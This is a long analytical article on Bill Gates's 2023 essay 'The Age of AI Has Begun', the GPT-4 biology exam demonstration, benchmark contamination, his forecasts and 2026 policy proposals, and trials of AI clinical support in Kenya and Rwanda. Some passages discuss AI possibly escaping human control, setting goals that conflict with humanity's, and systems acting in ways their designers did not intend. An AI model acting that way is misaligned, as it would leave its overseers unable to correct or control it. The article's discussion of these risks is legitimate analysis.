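# Bill Gates's essay "The Age of AI Has Begun" and the GPT-4 biology exam demonstration

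## The biology exam demonstration of 2022 and what it showed

Bill Gates published the essay *The Age of AI Has Begun* on his website, Gates Notes, on 21 March 2023. He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) was as fundamental a development as the personal computer or the internet, and that governments and philanthropy would have to make sure it helped the poor as well as the rich. He traced his conviction to an evening in 2022 when OpenAI, which would soon release the chatbot ChatGPT, showed him a program answering questions from a school biology exam. He called what he saw the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the windows, icons and pointer that replaced typed commands.

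Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975. By 2023 he worked full-time on philanthropy as co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled early visits to see a robot arm, a program that played the video game Dota and some of the company's first language models. He was not a neutral examiner, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, two months before the essay appeared.

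A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write. Gates saw an early version of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model first learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents from the internet and from licensed collections. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The company kept the model's size and the make-up of its training data secret.

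The Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, run by the nonprofit College Board, tests American high school students on college-level biology. It has 60 multiple-choice questions and six open-ended ones. Each part counts for half of the combined points, which convert to a score from 1 to 5. Gates compared a 5 to an A or A+ in a college course. According to the figures OpenAI used, about 15% of test-takers get a 5 and about 23% get a 4.

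### The challenge and the evening

Gates set his challenge in mid-2022. The models he had seen by then had impressed him but had not convinced him that they were of practical use. On his podcast, *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023), he told his guest Sal Khan that he had thought of the then-current model as "kind of an idiot savant". So he asked OpenAI for a model that could pass the AP Biology exam without having been specifically trained on the questions, since a model that had seen the answers could simply reproduce them. He chose biology because he thought the exam tests critical thinking as well as memory for facts. He expected to wait two or three years.

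OpenAI came back within months. About thirty people gathered at Gates's house, and the OpenAI team put 60 multiple-choice questions to the model, which got 59 right. It then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert marked the test and gave it a 5. Afterwards the group asked the model a non-scientific question, "What do you say to a father with a sick ..." Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

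In the essay, Gates did not name the expert or the exam paper, and he included none of the model's answers. Because the account comes from Gates, who hosted the demonstration and was impressed by it, it is worth comparing with his later retellings.

Gates's accounts of the timing mostly agree. On *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, got in touch in late August and came in early September. His accounts differ more on how long OpenAI took to meet his challenge. On the podcast he dated the challenge to June, about three months earlier, which fits the "few months" in his essay. In 2025, he told Microsoft Research that it took about six months. The earlier recollection is probably more accurate, but even six months would have been much less time than he expected.

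In the 2025 conversation, Gates also discussed the question the model missed. He said it answered most of the questions very well and got one totally wrong, which is consistent with 59 out of 60. The model erred because it was weak at mathematics, but the guests did not see this at once. It had been so good up to that point that they kept assuming the mistake was their own. The essay omits this detail, which shows how a run of right answers can lead capable people to trust a wrong one.

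### Khan Academy's questions

OpenAI's preparation to meet Gates's condition partly involved Khan Academy, the nonprofit that Sal Khan founded to offer free lessons and practice exercises online. Khan Academy later built the AI tutor Khanmigo on GPT-4.

Khan has given two accounts of how OpenAI approached him. In one, on *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he said the company contacted him a couple of weeks before "the first training" of its model. OpenAI wanted the model to be really good at AP Biology and asked whether it could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions, in Khan's paraphrase, "to either evaluate or train". Khan asked what his organisation would get in return, and OpenAI suggested it might get early access to the model.

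Khan (2024) later gave a tamer account in *Brave New Words*. He wrote that OpenAI was looking for trusted launch partners and wanted help evaluating the model on college-level biology, for which Khan Academy had thousands of questions. He did not mention training when describing the offer. He also described the demonstration he received, in which Altman and Brockman showed him a multiple-choice question from the College Board's website. Khan answered C, and GPT-4 also got it right. At his request, it explained its answer and why each of the other options was wrong, then wrote ten new questions of the same kind.

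The difference between evaluating and training is central to Gates's condition. If OpenAI only tested the model on Khan Academy's questions, the model learned nothing from them, but if OpenAI trained it on them, the model had already done thousands of practice problems written for the exam. Whether this would have broken the condition depends on how one reads it. A student who works through a book of practice questions has not cheated, but Gates was interested in whether a program could learn biology from general reading, and a 5 after heavy drilling is weaker evidence of that.

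Neither these accounts nor the other public statements settle whether the model was trained on the questions before the demonstration. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Education Week (2025) that the model OpenAI showed her organisation in 2022 was one it "had just finished training". That leaves little time between the request and the finished model, though a few thousand questions are a tiny amount of text and would not have needed much. According to show notes from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Khan Academy helped fine-tune GPT-4 (adjust it after its main training). The notes give no date and don't describe the material, which may have taught the model how to tutor rather than how to answer biology questions.

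The nearest thing to a denial is OpenAI's statement in its technical report that it "did no specific training" for the exams. The same report says the company deliberately mixed practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks into GPT-4's training to improve its mathematical reasoning. OpenAI was therefore willing to add exam-like material in at least one subject, but whether it did so for biology remains an open question.

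### A score of 5, and a 4 before it

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested it on many exams, including AP Biology, under more controlled conditions than those at the dinner demonstration. For the multiple-choice part, staff refined their prompts on one exam, then ran the model once on another for the final score. The prompt contained worked examples from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing each answer. The open-ended questions came from the 2022 exam, with any diagrams converted into written descriptions. The model answered each question once, and OpenAI marked the answers itself using the official scoring guidelines.

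GPT-4 scored a 5 on the AP Biology exam, getting 58 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and earning 85% of the open-ended points. The version without human-feedback training got 59 of 60, the same number Gates reported, but there is no evidence that the two tests used the same questions.

So the result at Gates's house holds up, but the improvement looks smaller because OpenAI also gave the exam to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and it scored a 4. The percentiles below compare the models with human test-takers.

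| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th percentile) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| USA Biolympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Chemistry | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

A 4 is a higher score than most students get on the exam. In the essay, Gates said he asked for a model that could "pass". A 3 is usually considered a pass, so GPT-3.5's 4 would have been enough. On the podcast, he remembered insisting on a 5, which GPT-3.5 would have missed by one grade.

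This does not show that Gates could have seen a model score a 4 in June 2022. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-3.5 taken from ChatGPT, which came out that November, after the demonstration. Gates had GPT-3, an older and weaker model, in mind when he set the challenge, and what he saw in September was a real improvement on it. But he saw the whole improvement in one evening, and some of it was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

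AP Biology was also a poor measure of improvement among models that already scored well. The top score is a 5, so a model with a 4 can gain only one point. The Biolympiad, a much harder contest for school students, can show larger gains at that level. GPT-3.5 placed in the bottom third of semifinalists, while GPT-4 placed in the top 1%. That result is better evidence of a leap in biology than the exam Gates cited.

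GPT-4's gains on other exams ranged from enormous in calculus to none on the two AP English exams. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), a smaller and more independent comparison, found a modest gain. GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on the researchers' own exam, 3.5 more than GPT-3.5 and about the same as the average student. The graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so its score is an estimate, but it is far below the 99th percentile.

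### Whether an exam score shows understanding

Gates told Khan in 2023 that to describe what GPT-4 did that evening, "you have to say understanding." The best-known argument against such conclusions, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared in AI Snake Oil the same month as Gates's essay. It raised concerns about whether test questions had been in GPT-4's training data and about what exams measure.

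The first complaint is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Narayanan and Kapoor had good evidence of it from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The engineer Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. It could also produce a link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title, so it had plainly memorised some of the problems.

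OpenAI had checked its exams for contamination. For each question, it removed the spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches and searched the main training data for them. If any of the three appeared there, the question counted as contaminated. In AP Biology, this flagged one of the 60 multiple-choice questions and none of the six open-ended ones. Dropping the flagged question lowers GPT-4's multiple-choice result from 96.67% to 96.61%.

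Narayanan and Kapoor called the method superficial, and they were right that its main weakness was missing copies of a question with the names and numbers changed. OpenAI conceded that small differences could hide a match, and that it never searched the data from the human-feedback stage. The second gap bears directly on the Khan Academy story, because any biology questions in that data would have gone unnoticed. However, the version of GPT-4 without that stage did just as well on the multiple-choice part, so whatever produced the score was in place earlier.

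For biology, the exam's date addresses the contamination worry better than OpenAI's search does. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they knew of no clean way to sort exam questions by date outside coding. But the six open-ended questions came from the 2022 exam, and they also wrote that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Unless later material got in during fine-tuning, the model had never seen those questions, and it still earned 85% of the points. This is the strongest evidence that the biology score did not come from memorized answers. It applies to OpenAI's 2023 test, but it is not known which questions the guests at Gates's house heard or how old those questions were.

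The objection that an exam may not measure the same abilities in a model as in a student is harder to answer. We trust a student's 5 in biology because people who can answer the questions can usually also do things the exam doesn't test directly, such as reason about an unfamiliar organism. Nobody had established that link for language models. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that memorisation is a matter of degree: a model trained on an enormous amount of text will have seen something close to nearly any exam question, and can get by with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. They added that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strong. Gates chose AP Biology because it demands critical thinking from students, but the score could not settle whether it demands the same from a model trained on so much text.

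The best reply is to test the model on harder questions that nobody wrote with a language model in mind. *The model student* reports GPT-4's results on nine graduate exams in the biomedical sciences, seven of them blinded. GPT-4 beat the student average on seven of the nine and every student on four. It did very well on short answers and essays, where guessing is of little help. It could answer several questions about figures from published papers, but it did poorly on figures showing simulated data. A sceptic would predict that pattern, since the model may have read literature about the published figures, and no such literature exists for the simulated ones.

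Sébastien Bubeck, who worked at Microsoft at the time and later joined OpenAI, told Microsoft Research a story that suggests the model could reason. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason, and he brought Gates a problem he thought such a model could never solve. Gates, who had just seen the demonstration, suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it immediately. This is one anecdote about one problem, but Bubeck chose the problem because he expected such a model to fail, which makes it a fairer test of reasoning than a question from an exam-preparation book.

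The evidence from 2022 and 2023 supports a narrower claim than "understanding". In the same 2025 conversation, Gates described his original aim more carefully, saying that a 5 would show that a model had taken in biological knowledge and stored it in an accessible way. The exam is decent evidence for that. But he had started from a fuller kind of learning, which he had not expected language models to show. He had in mind a person who reads a biology book and can use the knowledge "not only to pass a test but also to create new medicines", and no multiple-choice exam tests that second ability.

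## The claim that AI is the most important advance since the graphical user interface

Gates wrote in the essay that only two demonstrations in his life had struck him as revolutionary. The first was in 1980, when Charles Simonyi, a programmer then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, showed him a graphical user interface. The second was the biology exam.

Most computer users at the time typed commands they had to memorize. A graphical interface shows the choices on the screen, so people can learn their way around an unfamiliar program by looking. Gates recalled that he and Simonyi immediately began brainstorming about what they could do with it. Simonyi later joined Microsoft, Windows became the backbone of the company, and Gates said the ideas from that conversation helped set its agenda for the next 15 years. That period ended in 1995, when Microsoft released Windows 95. It took a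 long time and a great many new machines for the graphical interface to change computing.

Gates saw plain language as the next step in the same direction. Menus spare people from memorising commands, but users still have to know which program does the job and where to click. If a computer understands ordinary sentences, they can describe what they want. He expected written requests, in English and other languages, to eventually replace pointing and clicking as the main way of controlling a computer. He thought the time before AI would soon seem as distant as the days of typing at a C:> prompt.

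### Two claims about importance

Gates made two claims about AI's importance that need different evidence. He said the demonstration he saw in 2022 was the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. He also ranked the development of AI alongside that of the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

Taken literally, the first claim puts AI above every other advance between 1980 and 2022. These include the internet and the mobile phone, which both reached the general public in those years, but the second claim puts AI level with them. The two claims fit together better if Gates was ranking demonstrations, moments when he saw a computer do something he had not thought it could do. A single evening can support a claim like that, and the exam result supports it fairly well.

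The second claim is about society, so no demonstration could establish it. Gates expected AI to change how people work, learn, travel, get health care and communicate, and entire industries to reorganise around it. That would take decades to confirm. By August 2026 the industry was spending trillions of dollars on data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried an interview from The New York Times. The effect on work was smaller. That month Gates published a second long essay on AI, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. In an abridged version, printed as *Guest essay*, he wrote that white-collar jobs were "already being hit modestly".

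Gates has made the claim stronger since 2023. Pringle (2026) quoted his annual letter of January 2026: "Of all the things humans have ever created, AI will change society the most." He has added a third demonstration. In the New York Times interview, he said technology had truly stunned him in 1980, in 2022 and in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. He now considers such tools better at programming than he is, in a meaningful sense. Programming is the subject he knows best, so he can judge this better than he could judge biology answers.

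### The essay's forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the 2023 essay have no specific date. Gates said he was thinking about the next five to ten years, which means 2028 to 2033, so for most of them it is too early to say that they failed.

Gates began his productivity forecast with jobs in sales, customer service and document handling. He argued that these jobs require decisions but not continuous learning, and that companies already train people for them with examples of good and bad work. The same examples could train an AI, which would be like having a white-collar worker available to help. He thought this would make people more efficient and free them for other things, although governments would have to help some workers change jobs.

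In August 2026 Gates returned to sales and customer support, this time listing them with software engineering and paralegal work as the jobs AI might disrupt first. He seems to have been right about which work AI would reach but too hopeful about how it would affect the people doing it. He explained the difference in a passage reprinted in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). As long as an AI makes mistakes, someone has to check its work. Once it makes almost none, a company can let it run unsupervised and has a strong financial incentive to do so. On this argument, the improvement in accuracy that Gates looked forward to in 2023 would also put people out of work.

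Gates's evidence for job losses so far is thin. He pointed out that after generative AI spread, employment fell significantly among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but not among their older colleagues. AI taking over junior tasks would produce this pattern, but a hiring freeze for some other reason would produce roughly the same one, since it affects newcomers first.

Another forecast was the personal agent, a digital assistant that would read a user's emails, know about their meetings and handle scheduling and shopping across all their devices. Gates said in 2023 that the cost of training and running the models made this impossible for the time being, but that it had become a realistic goal. In GeekWire's *‘I am very concerned’* (2026), an August interview, he still described the agent in the future tense. He thought AI still lacked lasting memory that carries over from one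 context to another, and that it didn't know a person the way a human assistant does, with a sense of their relationships and how they think about their time. He was already sending his late-night questions to chatbots instead of colleagues, but he was still waiting for an agent that would replace separate applications.

Gates did set a deadline in his forecast about errors. He discussed hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, such as recommendations for hotels that don't exist. He thought the models were bad at distinguishing requests that call for invention, such as a story, from those that don't, such as travel advice. Gates also mentioned wrong answers to mathematics problems, the same weakness that had caused the model's one wrong answer at his house. He wrote that none of these were fundamental limitations and that he expected to see them "largely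 fixed in less than two years", so by March 2025.

The problems were not fixed by Gates's deadline. The Nightly's *Bill Gates*, an article from some time after September 2024, still described the best AI programs as "rife with errors". In August 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, Gates conceded that models still made mistakes and had until recently been unable to solve a simple Sudoku or count the Rs in "strawberry". He was closer to right in saying that the problems were not fundamental. By late 2026 the leading models were solving research problems in mathematics, and Gates attributed the general improvement to models that check their own work. His timing was too optimistic, more so for hallucinations than for mathematics.

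Gates estimated that strong AI, the essay's term for a system that can do everything a human brain can, was "a decade away or a century away". That range starts in 2033 and is wide enough to fit almost any outcome. He made a riskier claim when he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought strong AI substantially closer. His reasons were that AI did not control the physical world and could not establish its own goals.

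The first reason still partly holds. Gates wrote in 2026 that robots were behind AI software and that he expected them to start competing with people at some physical tasks only by the end of the decade. The second has weakened, since AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". Unintended behaviour isn't the same as a system having its own goals, but it makes the confident denial of 2023 harder to defend. By December he expected AI to be substantially better than people at most tasks soon. The systems that convinced him are language models like GPT-4 but much improved, which suggests that the breakthroughs of 2022 were a substantial step after all.

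### The argument on risk and the call for a pause

Besides technical errors, the essay discussed people misusing AI and AI escaping human control. Gates wrote only briefly about misuse, saying that AI, like most inventions, could serve good or malign purposes and that governments should work with private companies to limit the danger.

Gates gave more space to the risk of losing control of AI. He wrote that signals in the brain travel at 1/100,000th the speed of signals in a silicon chip. If developers found a learning method that worked for any subject and ran it at a computer's speed, the result would match the human brain at everything, with no practical limit on its memory or speed. It would probably be able to set its own goals, which might conflict with humanity's interests. Gates asked whether people should try to prevent such an AI from ever being developed. But he concluded that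 the problem was "no more urgent today" than before the latest advances, because the advances had not brought strong AI substantially closer.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because how urgent a problem is depends on how long the preparations take as well as on how far away it is. Gates said nothing about how long it would take to learn to control a strong AI. He also had a recent reason to distrust his sense of timing, since OpenAI had met his biology challenge far sooner than he expected. In his defence, he was surprised by the model's knowledge and fluency, whereas his argument about control depended on whether AI could form its own goals, and passing an exam is little evidence of that.

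An open letter that appeared in the same week called for a six-month pause on developing anything more advanced than GPT-4, the model Gates had just praised. Tesla CEO Elon Musk was an early signatory. According to Fortune (2023), he responded to one of Gates's essays on AI by saying that Gates's understanding of the subject "was limited. Still is."

In another essay in July 2023, Gates rejected a pause. He wrote that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". AI would have a big impact on education, he said, but so had handheld calculators and classroom computers, and society could learn from what had worked before. His disagreement with the signatories rests largely on that analogy. It implies that people can adapt to AI while they use it, but experience with calculators is a poor guide to how much time they will have if AI is a different sort of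 thing.

Readers concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, noticed the same part of the essay. One of them posted a summary, *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, on the forum LessWrong. It began by noting that Gates credited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, two books about the dangers of very powerful AI, with shaping his thinking, yet saw no new urgency. The post also highlighted his question about preventing strong AI, and it reported his views without arguing against them. In the discussion, one reader pointed to sizeable recent changes in the forecasts for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus, suggesting that at least some forecasters thought the past few months had changed something.

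### What changed by 2026

By August 2026 Gates no longer thought earlier technologies were a useful guide. "Analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading," he wrote. He repeated the point in December in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on his website. He called it "totally misleading" to compare AI to personal computers and the internet, as some people do when they argue that it will transform society without being radical or rapid.

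Two of Gates's reasons concern how quickly AI can spread. People can use it on the computers and phones they already own. It also adapts to its users, whereas people had to learn how to use earlier tools. The graphical interface had neither advantage in 1980, which is partly why it took so long to spread.

His remaining reason is that AI can replace human thinking. He argued that when Americans moved from farms to offices, the change took generations and the new jobs needed human minds. AI can do that kind of thinking, and it is arriving across the whole economy at once, so people who lose jobs in one industry can't find room in another. Many economists would reply that people underestimated future jobs in every earlier wave of automation. Gates knows this argument and told The New York Times that he was staking everything he knew on its being wrong this time. He conceded one exception that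 supports the critics. As software gets cheaper to produce, people will want more of it, so he expects software engineering to lose fewer jobs than other fields as long as humans remain better at tasks such as design.

Gates also told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a worry for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. He cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said on a podcast that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. Gates added that the industry had once said it would stop and think when it reached certain dangers, including help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, emotional dependence, mass job losses and loss of control. He thought it was now reaching all of them. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he called the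 chance of a "net negative outcome" on the current course very high.

This brought him close to the people who had called for the pause he rejected. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but that he didn't expect one. His objection is now that a slowdown won't happen, rather than that it is unnecessary.

In the August essay, Gates proposed new national and international institutions for AI, a tax on robots and on tokens (the units in which AI companies measure use of their models), and a category of "Human Reserved" work that people would keep doing even if machines could do it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates had identified the problem correctly but was wrong about parts of the solution, as Good Morning America reported. He could see the sense in taxing robots that replace workers, but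 he compared a tax on tokens to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter". A tax on tokens falls on every use of AI, whether or not it displaces anybody. Gates wanted to spare beneficial uses such as making medicine cheaper, so someone would have to decide which uses qualify.

### The seven steps

The letter of 4 December 2026 was more specific. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, called it a rare appeal for particular domestic laws from someone whose political work has mostly concerned global health. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, and Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, both listed the steps that Gates wants lawmakers to take in their first 100 days, starting in January 2027:

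1. Use AI in Congress itself, for example to analyse bills and budgets.
2. Fund trials of AI in public services while keeping human help available.
3. Create one office in the executive branch to direct AI policy across agencies.
4. Track job losses better, pay for retraining now and change tax rules to favour employment over automation.
5. Make developers share safety evaluations before they release their most advanced models and report serious incidents, and give regulators powers of enforcement.
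6. Set federal standards for AI companions that minors use, including age checks.
7. Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, with an early warning system that uses AI.

The fifth step is the biggest departure from 2023, when Gates asked only that governments work with the private sector. Fried reported that Gates also wants to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. The existing federal programme, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, asks companies to submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release but rules out a licensing requirement. Gates had complained to GeekWire in August that he could not tell what threshold the government was testing for or what would happen when a model crossed it. Lawmakers will have to answer the same questions about his proposal when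 they define "sufficiently powerful".

In the letter, Gates still thinks AI can do a great deal for health care and education, and that governments must make sure the benefits reach people who are not rich. The letter is also consistent with the 2023 essay's claim that AI was the biggest advance since the graphical interface, though that claim now looks cautious. Even in 2023 he predicted that innovation would come much faster than it did after the microprocessor, so he never quite held the view he attacks in the letter. But he no longer draws reassurance from comparing AI with earlier technologies, as he did most clearly in his July 2023 remarks about calculators.

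Gates has also reversed his position on which work only people can do. In 2023 he wrote that AI would free people to do things "that software never will," such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. In 2026 he asked Congress to consider reserving certain jobs for humans, including teaching, which would be necessary only if machines could otherwise take those jobs.

### Gates's financial interests

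Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, but the Gates Foundation Trust, which holds the foundation's money, still owned a large block of Microsoft shares when his essay appeared in 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*, the trust began reducing its stake in the last quarter of 2023 and sold its remaining 7.7 million shares, worth roughly $3.2 billion, in early 2026. Any profit on those shares belonged to the trust, not to Gates, and the sale is not evidence about any shares he may own himself.

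In the August 2026 essay, he addressed the issue directly. AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* quoted his statement that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". Outsiders can't check his motives, but they can compare what he recommends with what would benefit Microsoft.

In 2023 Gates's views matched Microsoft's interests. The company had just committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, and Gates praised OpenAI's model and described Microsoft's plan to build such models into Office, which is a good reason to be wary of his account of how stunning the demonstration was. By 2026 much of his advice went against the company's interests. A tax on tokens, for example, would make the AI that Microsoft sells to businesses more expensive to use. It is less clear that the rules on releasing models would hurt Microsoft, because large companies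 can afford safety evaluations more easily than small ones, and a ban on removable safeguards would mainly hurt developers who give their models away. Gates's ties to Microsoft don't affect whether AI differs from earlier technologies in the ways he describes, since anyone can check how fast it spreads and which jobs it replaces without relying on him.

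## AI for health in poor countries

In the essay, Gates wrote that the world's worst inequity was in health. About five million children under five were dying each year, half as many as two decades earlier. Nearly all of them were born in poor countries and died of preventable causes such as diarrhoea and malaria. He found it hard to imagine a better use of AI than saving their lives.

Poor countries have far too few health workers, so a tool that lets each worker do more could save many lives. But companies build products for customers who can pay, and poor families mostly can't. Gates thought market forces would more likely widen the gap between rich and poor than close it, so governments and philanthropy would have to pay for AI that serves the poorest.

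### The proposed uses and their conditions

Gates expected AI to take over paperwork such as insurance claims and notes from a doctor's visit. In the June 2025 conversation with Microsoft Research, Sébastien Bubeck said that software that listens to a consultation and writes it up had seemed "borderline dangerous" two years earlier because of hallucinations. By 2025 it was mostly working, and many places were using it. Automating paperwork probably helps village health workers less, because they file few insurance claims.

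The essay also described uses aimed more directly at poor countries. AI could support health workers who have little training, for example with ultrasound machines that almost anyone can operate. Patients could use it to judge how serious a problem is and whether to seek treatment. In drug discovery, software could search for weak points in a pathogen, design drugs to attack them and eventually predict side effects and doses. Gates wanted the Gates Foundation to make sure that these tools were used against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The drug discovery forecast will take the longest to judge, because a new drug still needs years of clinical trials however quickly a computer designs it.

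Gates made a similar case for farming. AI could help develop better seeds, advise farmers on what to plant in their soil and weather, and speed up work on medicines for livestock.

Gates wrote that AI models for poor countries would need to be trained on different diseases, work in local languages, and allow for patients who live far from a clinic or can't afford to miss work. People would also need evidence that the tools did more good than harm. The tools would therefore have to be carefully tested and properly regulated, so AI would be adopted more slowly in health than in other fields.

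The condition about languages and diseases has been easier to meet than Gates suggested. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Local doctors and nurses and five language models answered them, and experts scored a sample of the answers on a five-point scale. The best models, Google's Gemini 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5, and Gemini 2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, although Meditron, a specialised medical model, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, while a clinician's cost $3.80 or more.

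However, the set-up favoured the models. The researchers had trained the health workers to include every relevant detail, nurses discarded incomplete questions, and each exchange ended after one answer. The study was more like an exam than a normal day's work, and it involved no patients.

### The comparison with no doctor

Gates responded to worries about AI errors by writing in the essay that humans make mistakes too, and that having no access to medical care is also a problem. He made the point more strongly in 2025, telling Microsoft Research that most people in Africa never meet a doctor in their lives, so AI advice is extremely valuable there "because you're comparing it to nothing". He concluded that low-income countries would have to use AI more radically than any rich country ever would.

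*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. People who never see a doctor may still see another health worker. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report*, Gates described Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda who is often the first person families turn to when someone falls ill. Her patients' alternative to AI advice is her care, and Gates wrote that she is very good at her job and that her work saves lives.

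Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who reached the health system but didn't get good enough care. To help these people, an AI has to provide better care than a health worker does, which is harder than helping people who have no care at all.

For people who really have no one to ask, the comparison is fairer, but a wrong answer can still leave them worse off, because people without a doctor don't always do nothing when someone is ill. Suppose a child has a fever and the nearest clinic is four hours away. If an AI wrongly says the fever is harmless, and the mother would have stayed at home anyway, the mistake changes nothing. If she would otherwise have gone to the clinic, the child could die because of the mistake. If the AI wrongly tells her to go, she loses a day's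 wages.

Gates's argument is strongest for advice that people can follow at home and that does little harm if wrong, such as how to keep a child with diarrhoea hydrated. It is weakest for reassurance. Advice to seek treatment falls in between, since it helps only if there is a clinic to go to.

### Tools for health workers

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced the best evidence on AI support for health workers. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer types up a visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark offers advice, and a red mark requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. Penda put Kenyan guidelines and examples into GPT-4o's instructions instead of training a special model.

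*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits.

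Patients reported much less of a difference. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want a second study.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't. The warnings began to have more effect after Penda coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Without this support, a clinic might have got much less from the software.

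The second study, by Agweyu and colleagues, was a randomized trial that focused on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, so that differences in outcomes could be attributed to the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

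| | With AI Consult | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this was not statistically significant. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That is easy to misread because the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group.

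The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer of PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial also provides little evidence about the child deaths that Gates most wanted to prevent, because only 23% of the patients were under five and six patients of any age died.

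The tool did improve the clinicians' notes. Kenyan family doctors were considerably more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans written with its help. Patients may have benefited too, but too few of them were seriously ill for this to show. Or the AI may have made the records look better without changing the care very much. There is some support for the second explanation, since the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in the diagnosis of malnutrition and high blood pressure.

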